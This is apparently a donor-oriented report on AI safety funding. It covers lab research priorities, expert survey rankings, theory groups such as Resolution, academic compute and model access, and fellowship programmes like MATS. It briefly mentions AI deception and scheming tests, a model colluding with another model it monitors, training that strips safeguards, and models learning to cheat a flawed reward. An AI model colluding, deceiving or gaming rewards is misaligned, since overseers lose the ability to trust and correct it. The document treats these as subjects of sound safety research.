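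A government has provided much of the money for safety by design. The *Safeguarded AI* programme at ARIA, a British state research agency, has £59 million to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper" system that would reduce the risks from other AI. Resolution, a new theory group, believes that most safety research at the labs has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental. Resolution has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the 2024 count.

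That count included no lab papers on control, yet by 2026 Anthropic had the agent-monitoring systems that METR tested. Redwood Research, which donors fund, had written the only paper explicitly about control that Delaney and colleagues knew of. So labs may take up a neglected idea once someone shows them that it works. A grant can succeed by ending the neglect, and the donor should then move on to other work.

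These verdicts are less precise than repeating the count would make them, because a few papers can show that a lab does some work of a given type but not how much. Still, a donor who committed five years of funding to model organisms in autumn 2024 would soon have seen a lab doing similar work. Forecasts like these are probably good for about a year, so it makes sense to re-estimate what labs will do (p in the earlier formula) at each renewal and after any serious incident.

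Fundraisers' claims about neglect need the same check. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker, published an appeal called *The case for independent AI safety funding* around the time the labs launched their joint fund in late 2023. It listed defence against adversarial attacks among the areas that labs largely neglected. But robustness, which includes that work, was the third-largest category in the count.

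### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage, and tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

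Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.22, tests for deception and scheming 20.19, monitoring of AI agents 19.70, and tests of hacking ability 19.13. Theory generally ranked below practical testing and monitoring.

Of the 515 people invited, only 53 took part, and each rated only the areas they knew. The top-ranked area's importance score came from three people, and the area would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. The invitations went mainly to people who had published in the listed areas and have reasons to think well of their own subjects, so it isn't surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

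A high score also doesn't mean that a donor's money would add much. Labs and AISI already test models for help with weapons and hacking, and after Hugging Face labs have little need for a grant to start monitoring their agents. The survey asked about measurable progress in two years, which puts theory at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could do. Some involved protecting models from theft, and others understanding how models reason and what they know. Those results give some support to much larger grants, but the survey didn't ask what $100 million would achieve.

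### Research on AI in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked for research on problems that appear after a product's release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five AI companies and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with these topics.

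Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the gap, since a company may not want to publish evidence that its chatbot is addictive. But the universities don't sell chatbots, and their share was hardly higher. A better explanation for the universities is that the companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outside researchers mostly can't see them. More grants for university research would run into the same obstacle, so a donor interested in these harms would do better to fund work on rules that give researchers access to the data. The subject also suits funders who care about AI's effects on society. The Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, helped pay for the study.

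### What conceptual research tries to settle

Paper counts and expert surveys are least informative about conceptual research, because it has few papers and few experts. Researchers in this area try to work out what alignment, agency or safety is, and look for theory that could give guarantees.

Agent foundations is the most abstract part of this research. Researchers try to define "agent", "goal" and "optimisation" precisely enough to prove things about them. For example, standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real machine does, so theorists have worked out how a machine could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Results like this might one day help people design an AI whose behaviour is predictable in situations too dangerous to test. Labs have little reason to do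 this work because they can't use the results in next year's product, and the results might suggest that they should have built a different kind of system.

Some alignment theorists try to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's internal structure, without waiting to see it. Suppose a model would do something catastrophic once in a billion uses. A million tests would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but if a product using the model handled a billion requests, it would happen about once. Mathematicians at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley want a formula that would predict what an AI system will do, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian article based on a New York Times report. The centre has eight employees and is led by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training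 chatbots on human feedback. In an introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Rob Wiblin describes the centre's work as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. A company that expects its methods to keep working for the next few releases has little reason to pay for that.

Theorists who study cooperation between AI systems want to know when agents will keep agreements and when they will collude. Unlike people, software agents can show each other their source code. For example, two programs might each gain 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gains 3 and its victim nothing. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself gets 2 points against its copy. An opponent that tries to exploit it gets only 1, so neither side gains by switching to a cheating program. But cooperation fails if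 the two programs differ by even one character, so theorists are looking for less brittle versions. Cooperation can also be dangerous, for example if a model colludes with another model it is supposed to monitor. Lab leaders have taken some interest in the field. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports it. But a lab that paid for research into better agreements between agents would share the benefit with all its competitors.

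Research on moral status concerns whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter in themselves, and what people would owe them if they did. The answer could determine whether it is wrong to delete a model or to train it in certain ways. A lab could lose a lot if AI systems were found to have moral status, and few people would trust a lab-funded finding that they don't. Labs do give the question some attention. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) mentions Anthropic's concern for the "wellbeing" of its model Claude and a Google DeepMind paper on a coming fight over AI welfare. But donors still have more reason to fund this work than most, because its value depends so heavily on who pays for it. It also needs little money, since philosophers and psychologists can do much of it without training models.

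### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at Britain's AISI when he and colleagues launched Resolution, initially called Sequent, in June 2026. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he has worked on everything from early alignment theory to production models. His co-founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how models develop during training. One of them, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post to work on it. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years.

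The group wants principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. Some would come from a better scientific understanding of how models learn, and the rest from what mathematicians call asymptotic guarantees. Such a theorem shows that, for a chosen tolerance ε, there is some amount N of training and data beyond which the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most ε. This may be less useful than it sounds, because the theorem need not specify N, and a lab might never be able to afford that much training and data. Resolution plans to prove such theorems under simplifying assumptions and then push real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove them for neural networks as labs build them.

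Resolution wants several kinds of theorist in one organisation because their results depend on each other. Debate, a method that Irving helped devise, has two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a human judge. Game theory may show that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. But debate is useless as a safeguard if training never leads the models to that strategy, and learning theory is needed to find out whether it does. Groups that share results every six months would have only a few chances to combine their ideas if superintelligence is a few years away.

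Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is the only funder so far. If the base grant were spread over three years and 60 people, it would come to $600,000 per person a year, including computing. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the largest the funder has made in AI safety. It equals 40% of what Open Philanthropy gave to the whole field in 2025.

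The grant adds less than its size suggests, because Resolution's founders already worked on alignment, some of them at AISI, which the government had already committed to fund until the end of the decade. AISI now has to replace its chief scientist and part of a team that ran a £30 million research programme. The grant does pay for scale, computing and researchers working in the same building, and it lets Resolution hire mathematicians who would otherwise have stayed in other fields. The number of these newcomers matters more than the number of existing alignment researchers it brings together. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may worsen the shortage for others.

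Irving and his colleagues could also have joined a lab, which would have given them better access to models. They chose to stay independent, partly because "we might need to yell" if they find that alignment is harder than the labs believe. They also thought a lab's urgent problems would draw them away from theory. The first reason is a strong argument for philanthropic money. If Resolution proved that a popular safety method must fail in certain conditions, a lab relying on that method would have a strong reason to keep the result quiet.

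### Bringing in mathematicians

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute started in September 2026 with $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, had won the Fields Medal that summer. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI engineers on ways to quantify AI risks. Tsimerman's co-founder is Andrew Critch of Berkeley, and the first semester starts in January 2027, according to Jackson's German interview with Tsimerman, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. The institute is still looking for other donors. It hopes to expand to between 30 and 100 mathematicians by September 2027, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

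Most of these professors would otherwise spend the semester on problems unrelated to AI, so their work on safety would be almost entirely new. If 30 came, the $10 million would come to about $330,000 each, including the cost of setting up the institute. The weakness of the plan is that a professor might spend most of the one semester learning what the problems are and then go home.

BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported in the summer that Tsimerman would leave Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, because he thought a lab was the best place for it. Accounts differ on whether he started there. But OpenAI was willing to hire one of the world's best pure mathematicians for safety work, so donors can't assume that labs have no interest in theorists. Labs are much less likely, though, to hire 30 theorists for a semester and let them publish what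 they like.

### Is theory worth the money?

A mathematician can spend five years on a definition of "agent" that describes no actual machine without noticing, whereas an engineer whose safeguard doesn't work usually finds out when somebody breaks it. To address this, Resolution says it will alternate between proofs and experiments, using each to catch errors in the other. This plan is convincing for learning theory, whose predictions researchers can test on existing models. It is less convincing for agent foundations, and least convincing for claims about systems far more capable than any that exist. Resolution concedes that its proofs will be about simplified cases and that even a formal proof needs testing.

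No theory nonprofit has yet changed how labs train their most capable models, as Resolution admits. Training on human feedback, which Irving helped develop early on, shows that safety research can become standard practice. But labs had a commercial reason to adopt that method because it made chatbots much more helpful. A theorem that only makes a rare disaster less likely has no such benefit, so a regulator would have to require its use, or a lab would have to be willing to accept a commercial disadvantage.

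Progress is also hard to measure. Grantmakers can count papers, but that rewards theorists for proving easy theorems. In an interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving argued that useful results could fall well short of a proof of safety. For example, theorists might show that one family of training methods works and another meets a particular obstacle, so labs would know which methods to drop. Donors could look for such results, but Resolution announced no conditions about research results. The extra $52 million depends on hiring and computing, which a group can achieve without making research progress.

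A donor could improve on this at little cost. Before each renewal, the grantee would write down which conjectures it expects to settle and what a lab should do differently if they are true. Outside mathematicians would then check the proofs, and engineers at two or more labs would say whether they had changed anything as a result. The engineers' answers might be discouraging for the first few years, but the donor would learn whether labs had read and rejected a theorem or never heard of it.

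It's also possible that few people do this work because it isn't very good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, has largely moved away from it because it became pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time. In 2024 Open Philanthropy judged most such research to be below its funding bar. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a list of charities he recommends, worries about people "doing decision theory into the void", where nobody reads the papers or acts on them. He still thinks the work deserves support, because so few people do it and progress would be very valuable. That argument also needs some estimate of the chance of progress, since without one it would justify funding almost any long shot.

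Irving thinks AI companies neglect theory because they have repeatedly succeeded by tinkering and so have never needed it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that theory would work. A more useful question is whether a lab would profit if the research succeeded. A lab would gain almost nothing from proof that its models have moral status, or from agreements between agents that help every company equally, so its lack of interest is little evidence of the work's value. But a theory of how training shapes behaviour could help a lab build better products. If labs with thousands of staff put little into it, they probably think it will fail or take too long. They could be wrong, since a company may reject a 5% chance of success that a donor would fund, but their judgement should count against the work.

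Time is the most serious problem. Resolution says all of its bets could fail and hopes at least one will succeed. With five independent bets, each with a 5% chance, at least one would succeed 23% of the time. But all five would fail if superintelligence arrived before any of them was ready. Suppose there is an 80% chance of that, and each bet has a 25% chance otherwise. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 15%. These numbers are invented, and 15% might still justify the grant. Adding a sixth theory with the same deadline would help less than finding one that could produce something useful by 2028. Resolution is relying on AI to speed up the mathematics, but the labs have the best models and could use them for theory too.

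### How neglected the field still is

Alignment theory is no longer short of money. Resolution and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute will have $170 million between them if Resolution gets its conditional funds, and British programmes add tens of millions of pounds. Another general grant to Resolution in 2027 would probably add little, because it will still be trying to hire people with the money it already has. One funder made the field's biggest decision in six weeks, so a second donor would add more by supporting a theory group that disagrees with Resolution's approach.

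We can infer much less from the large grants about the rest of conceptual research. Mowshowitz listed seven groups that work on agent foundations, decision theory and related mathematics. He estimates that six of them would each need at most about $2 million to fill their whole budget, and that two of those would need less than $250,000 each. Together the six would need no more than about $8.5 million, roughly a twentieth of Resolution's grant. The groups vary a lot in quality. One is looking for a mathematical basis for ethics, partly in eastern philosophy, and Mowshowitz has seen signs that the project is "rather bonkers". A donor who can't judge the mathematics should pay somebody who can before funding any of them.

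Resolution may relieve some of this shortage. It lists agent foundations and game theory among its interests, and its base grant includes a small budget for grants to others. But at first it will cover only some of its areas of interest. It also pays well above normal nonprofit salaries, so a group of three with $500,000 a year could easily lose its best theorist to Resolution and close. Donors could prevent some of these losses by asking small groups how much they need to keep their people for three years, and giving them that amount.

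Research on the moral status of AI models has no equivalent of Resolution. Good Ventures is again open to funding it, so a new donor should first find out what Good Ventures now pays for. If it pays for little, a donor giving a few million dollars a year would be one of the main funders of this research. Ideally that donor would own no shares in AI companies, because a finding that models can suffer might cost the companies that own them a lot of money.

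## Compute and model access for academics

Most academic safety research needs processors, access to the inner workings of the strongest models, and engineers who can keep a large experiment running. AI companies have far more of all three. Donors can pay for processors and engineers, but they can't buy access to the inner workings of a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces) private.

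### How large the gap is

AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. In the questionnaire, which appears in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), respondents said which kinds of GPU their university had and how long they could use one, two, four and so on, up to 64 or more. The time limit matters because a university can own 64 GPUs and still let nobody use all of them for longer than a day.

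*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in a larger sample. The study collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors from 118 institutions. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, and 46% of the authors whose accounts could be compared with their papers had used more than they reported. Researchers also chose their projects knowing how many GPUs they could get, so the median can't show what they would have tried with 400 GPUs.

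Researchers' access to compute is far from equal. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 15 of the 229 people who answered its question about GPUs had about 86% of the total. The survey covered language researchers in companies as well as universities.

AI companies have far more computing power than universities. After Princeton bought 300 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, counted it among the best-equipped universities in the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, more than 5,000 times Princeton's purchase. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

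It's less clear how much the shortage holds research back. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, found that respondents were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. The heaviest users of compute worried about it most. The survey is a few years old, and AI research has since come to rely on much larger models, but it suggests that a donor who gave every safety professor the same number of GPUs would waste many of them.

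### What $10 million buys

Nebius, a cloud company, has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, a $10 million grant would buy 2.2 million H100-hours, about 0.9% of the 246 million that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model.

The share of the run that $10 million would cover stays small at other prices. Digital Citizen reported a market rate approaching $3 in August, which would bring the share to 1.4%. IntuitionLabs put Amazon's October price for capacity booked and paid for in advance at $5.97, which would cut the share to 0.7%. Epoch AI based its estimate on vague public statements by xAI and warns that it is very uncertain, but even if the true figure were half as large, $10 million would cover less than 2% of the run at Nebius's price.

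Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, assuming about $2 per H100-hour. At $4.50 an hour, the same run would cost $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient Giving is likely to spend on all of AI safety in 2026. No donor is going to match this spending, and the $10 million grant buys only as much compute as OpenAI's data centres could supply in about 80 minutes.

For a university, though, 2.2 million hours is a lot. It would keep about 250 H100s running for a year, enough to give 63 research groups four each.

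### Which experiments need that scale

Most safety experiments don't involve training a large model from scratch. In the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, only research on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, was associated with significantly more GPUs. About 13% of the papers studied pre-training. Nearly half studied how finished models behave, and another 36% studied changes made to a model after pre-training.

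A few safety questions require pre-training at or near the scale of a frontier lab. One is whether removing material on how to make pathogens from the training data leaves a very capable model unable to explain how to make one. Another is how new abilities emerge as models grow, which ranked first in the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Academics can look for trends across a series of small models, but they can't be sure those trends hold at a thousand times the scale.

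Much of the rest can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists experiments of this kind that the company, an AI developer, would like to support:

- Train a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, and see whether it starts to misbehave in unrelated tasks.
- Try to strip out a model's safeguards with further training, and measure how much effort that takes.
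- Train a model to defend computer networks, and check whether it also gets better at attacking them.
- Reward a model with a flawed scoring system, and look for early signs that it is learning to cheat.

Experiments on the largest open-weight models fall between these two groups. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 13 of them, and probably 16 because cloud companies usually rent them out in groups of eight. Sixteen H100s cost about $52,000 a month at Nebius's price. An academic with four GPUs and no cloud budget can't run this kind of experiment, but a modest grant makes it possible. Donors' money probably achieves more here than anywhere else in academic computing.

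The best open-weight models are also only 6–7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that lag stays the same, an academic who studies AI hacking could wait that long and get a model about as capable as today's best. But that model would have a different training history. Only OpenAI has the internal model that drove most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers elsewhere can't find out why it behaved as it did, however much compute they have.

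### Who supplies academics

The table compares some of the main sources of compute and model access for academics.

| Source | Amount | Main conditions | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Computing time for 3 or 12 months | Researchers must be based in the US | The government, or the companies that donate the time |
| UK research computers | Computing time | Researchers apply project by project | Ministers, through the budget |
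| Thinking Machines credits | Up to $50,000 per grant | Safety research on open-weight models | The company |
| Voltage Park's donated GPUs | 1 million H100-hours in total | Researchers apply through NAIRR | The company, or nobody once the hours run out |
| Schmidt Sciences' first safety programme | $10M for 27 projects | Basic research on the safety of language models | Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI for the model access |

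**Public programmes.** The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lets researchers use computers and AI services provided by federal agencies and companies. Applicants write a three-page proposal, and reviewers decide on the shorter awards within two weeks, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, with teams from every branch of science. Safety was among the subjects of the first 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), but safety researchers have to compete with people working on subjects such as medical diagnosis. Demand exceeded supply from the beginning. In 2024 the head of the National Science Foundation, which leads NAIRR, said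 that reviewers had judged 50 projects worth supporting and that he lacked the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent. Congress has still not passed a law authorizing it. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes the latest attempt and notes that the pilot kept running after President Trump revoked the executive order that had launched it.

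Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 processors. In a year it could supply roughly 20 times as many processor-hours as $10 million buys. British plans have been less steady than the American ones. In 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of promised computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the Edinburgh machine a year later. Academics who work on alignment can also apply to the Alignment Project, which pays for people and compute. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grantees, it put the project's total funding at £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic is also a backer.

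**Lab credits.** Other labs offer credits or free accounts for their own models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten access programmes for academics, six of them run by labs. Five of the ten accepted only certain types of institution, and six did not specify how long access would last. If the duration isn't specified, the lab could end access next month, so a doctoral student can't safely plan a three-year project around it.

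**Donated processors.** NSF announced a gift of computing from Voltage Park, a cloud company. The same amount would cost $4.5 million at Nebius's current rental price. Companies can make such gifts most easily when they have idle GPUs, so the gifts may become rarer as rents rise.

**Philanthropic grants.** The 27 awards from Schmidt Sciences averaged $370,000. At today's price, that would keep about nine H100s running for a year, with nothing left for salaries. The programme therefore relied partly on others. Schmidt Sciences said that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, would provide computing and that OpenAI would provide access to its models. One grantee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. The foundation's 2026 call offers much more, with awards from under $1 million to over $5 million (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy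 AI Research*). Applicants can ask for money for computing or for time on the foundation's own GPUs.

### Should donors or governments pay?

The argument for leaving compute to governments is that it is expensive and soon goes out of date. The point about expense is right. The most expensive supercomputer in June 2022 was a public American machine that cost $200 million, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware. Governments are falling behind companies too, but they can still pay for machines that would use up a foundation's entire budget.

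GPUs from the H100's generation remain useful, which weakens the claim that compute soon goes out of date. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, and that even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows a smaller rise in the median listed price of GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 two years later, while older models became cheaper. The more immediate risk is that rising rents will shrink what a grantee can do on a fixed budget. If rents rise 35%, the same money buys about a quarter fewer hours, so donors would do better to book computing in advance or promise a number of hours instead of a sum.

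Governments also buy compute for science in general. CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that NSF is offering $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs, at $4–12 million each over five years. The money pays for coordination and training, while the hubs' partners, among which NSF names philanthropic organisations, have to provide the computers. A donor who cares about safety should be wary of joining, because most of the computing time would go to other subjects unless the agreement reserved some for safety research.

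The case for donor funding is that credits make academics depend on the labs they study. A researcher who needs another $50,000 in credits next year has a reason to describe this year's results gently. Even when an outside organization manages the money, control can shift to the companies. An outside institute first ran the AI Safety Fund, which was partly funded by labs. When the institute announced in 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four AI companies, took over the fund.

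Donors can cheaply remove much of academics' dependence on AI labs for model access. If a foundation pays for a group's use of a closed model at the normal price, the lab no longer chooses which projects get help, although it could still close the account. Open-weight models give researchers more secure access, since nobody can take back a copy they have downloaded. So donors have a good case for funding medium-sized experiments on open-weight models, but a poor one for building large computers.

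Funders may get even more from hiring engineers. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center says NSF paid it in 2025 to assign a specialist to each of 30 NAIRR projects. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, which is a guess, the same money would rent about six H100s all year. A group that already has GPUs but keeps losing weeks to crashed training runs would gain more from a share of that engineer's time than from six more GPUs.

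### Money or permission

Permission limits academic research on the strongest models more than compute does. Labs usually let outsiders send a closed model questions and read its answers. But a researcher studying whether a model is concealing something may want to examine its internal calculations, alter them and see what changes, or compare versions from different stages of training. Credits don't include that kind of access. A lab may refuse it for good reasons, such as the risk that someone steals the weights, or because it doesn't want to know what an independent professor might find. Evaluators have the same problem, but a lab gains something from giving a well-known evaluator access.

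Academics may then need permission from their own university. Lavinda, a professor, reports winning a free 25-person workspace from an AI provider. The university required a review of even free AI tools, so Lavinda requested one and got an automatic ticket, but had no substantive reply eighteen days later. This is only one case over a short period. But in eight or nine of the ten programmes (two AI-assisted readings of the terms disagreed), the public terms did not make clear that a winner could start the intended work without someone else's approval. A donor could fix this kind of delay by paying for a few weeks of a university administrator's time.

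Donors have less influence over the labs. They could pay for secure rooms where academics work on a closed model under supervision, and for lawyers to write a standard agreement that protects the lab's weights and the academics' right to publish. That would make it cheaper for a lab to grant access, but the lab could still refuse. The American bill to put NAIRR into law would include "structured access to AI models", which might give universities more bargaining power with labs than each professor has alone.

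Money and engineers are the main limits on research with open-weight models, and funders can pay for both. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 programme is for research into why frontier systems learn goals that fail under pressure, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Academics can study part of that question on open-weight models. For the part that requires closed models, a foundation should get a lab's written agreement on access before it invites proposals, because the foundation has more bargaining power than any of its applicants.

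## Training people and starting organisations

Grants for computing or outside evaluators achieve little without people who can do the work, and donors have paid to train many of those people. Newcomers often start with a short course, such as one of BlueDot Impact's online courses. Some then join a mentored research programme, where they spend about three months on a project with an experienced supervisor. Others use grants to take a doctorate or change careers, and Coefficient Giving has funded both. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships.

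MATS, the best-known mentored programme, is growing. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round (MATS, 2026), which has 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The summer 2025 round had 98 fellows and 57 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2025*). MATS now runs three rounds a year instead of two.

| Programme | Length | Intake | Spending on each person | Outcome it claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
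| BlueDot Impact | Short online courses | Over 4,500 in total by October 2025 | Not public | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 12–16 | £11,000 stipend | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months for some | 120 in summer 2026 | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, plus housing, meals and travel | 80% work in AI safety or security |
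| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months | Unclear | About $55,000 stipend | Over 40% hired by Anthropic |

The MATS spending comes from *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The figures for Anthropic's fellowship and the LASR stipend come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled site, and are the least reliable in the table. None of these sums covers the full cost. MATS, for example, also employs research managers and rents offices, so it spends more than $27,000 per fellow.

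### What the 80% figure leaves out

Coefficient Giving cites MATS's report that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. MATS limits the claim to people who graduated before 2025. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many of them MATS brought into the field. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and applicants that strong had a good chance of finding safety work anyway.

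*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reviews what 17 programmes publish. Its author, Laura Thomas-Walters, is an evaluation specialist with no stake in them. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. In MATS's alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters also points out that a placement adds nobody to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

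She proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. If the two groups were about equally promising, the programme would account for most of any later difference in their careers. At MATS, the line between them seems fairly arbitrary. In three cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. These figures probably understate how informative the applications are, because mentors rate only people who got in, but they support treating applicants near the line as similar.

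Most individual programmes are too small to measure their effect precisely, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling their data. MATS could still learn something from its own data by comparing its 120 summer fellows with the 63 people on its waiting list. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list were working in AI safety 18 months later, the true gap would probably be between 6 and 34 percentage points. Most of the career information would come from LinkedIn and conference papers, though the programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications this way.

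Rejected applicants complicate the comparison because they keep applying to fellowships. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes an applicant who had been rejected by OpenAI's safety fellowship and the Astra programme, and whom eight of nine MATS research groups turned down before the ninth accepted them. If most applicants who narrowly miss out on MATS join another fellowship, MATS will appear to add little even if fellowships as a whole add a lot. A pooled study could avoid this by also following people who got into none of the fellowships.

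The size of the gap matters a lot to a donor. Suppose, hypothetically, that MATS spends $60,000 per fellow, or $7.2 million on a cohort of 120. If 80% of the cohort go into safety, the cost is $75,000 for each of those 96 people. If 60% of the cohort would have done so anyway, MATS has added only 24 people, at $300,000 each. If half of those 24 took jobs that someone equally good would have filled, the cost per added person rises to $600,000. Resolution's grant provides roughly that much per researcher per year, so MATS could still be a good use of money even on fairly pessimistic assumptions.

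Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, including people who would have entered it eventually. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. The founder of Apollo Research said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. One organisation like that could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. A study of applicants near the admission cutoff would probably miss this effect, because future founders may be well above the cutoff, though the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

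Kidd is reluctant to experiment on new cohorts because he thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away and each cohort matters. That is a fair objection to admitting people by lottery, but it doesn't rule out looking up what happened to past applicants. He also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Publishing them would take almost no effort and would help every other donor to training programmes.

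### Who benefits from a trained researcher

The usual argument for donor funding is that training helps every employer in the field. An organisation that trains a researcher may lose her to a rival that makes a better offer. Each employer therefore trains fewer people than employers as a group would want, and donors should pay for the rest.

Trainees heading for a lab salary could reasonably borrow to pay for their training, as law students do, because skills that many employers want lead to higher pay. Borrowing is much less reasonable for someone who will start a nonprofit. Labs can also benefit from the training they fund by hiring the trainees. If Anthropic does hire 40% of its fellows, it gets a large part of the benefit of training them.

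A stronger objection is that donors subsidise the labs' recruitment if many graduates go to work for labs. The largest group of mentors at MATS starts with a session, run by Anthropic, where researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere pitch projects to fellows. MATS says that people from this group often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood. A lab can watch a candidate work for three months while somebody else pays the stipend. The labs do contribute their researchers' time, since MATS doesn't pay mentors. If that time is worth $500 an hour, which is a guess, the minimum of one hour a week for 12 weeks comes to $6,000 per fellow, less than a quarter of the $27,000 for stipend and computing.

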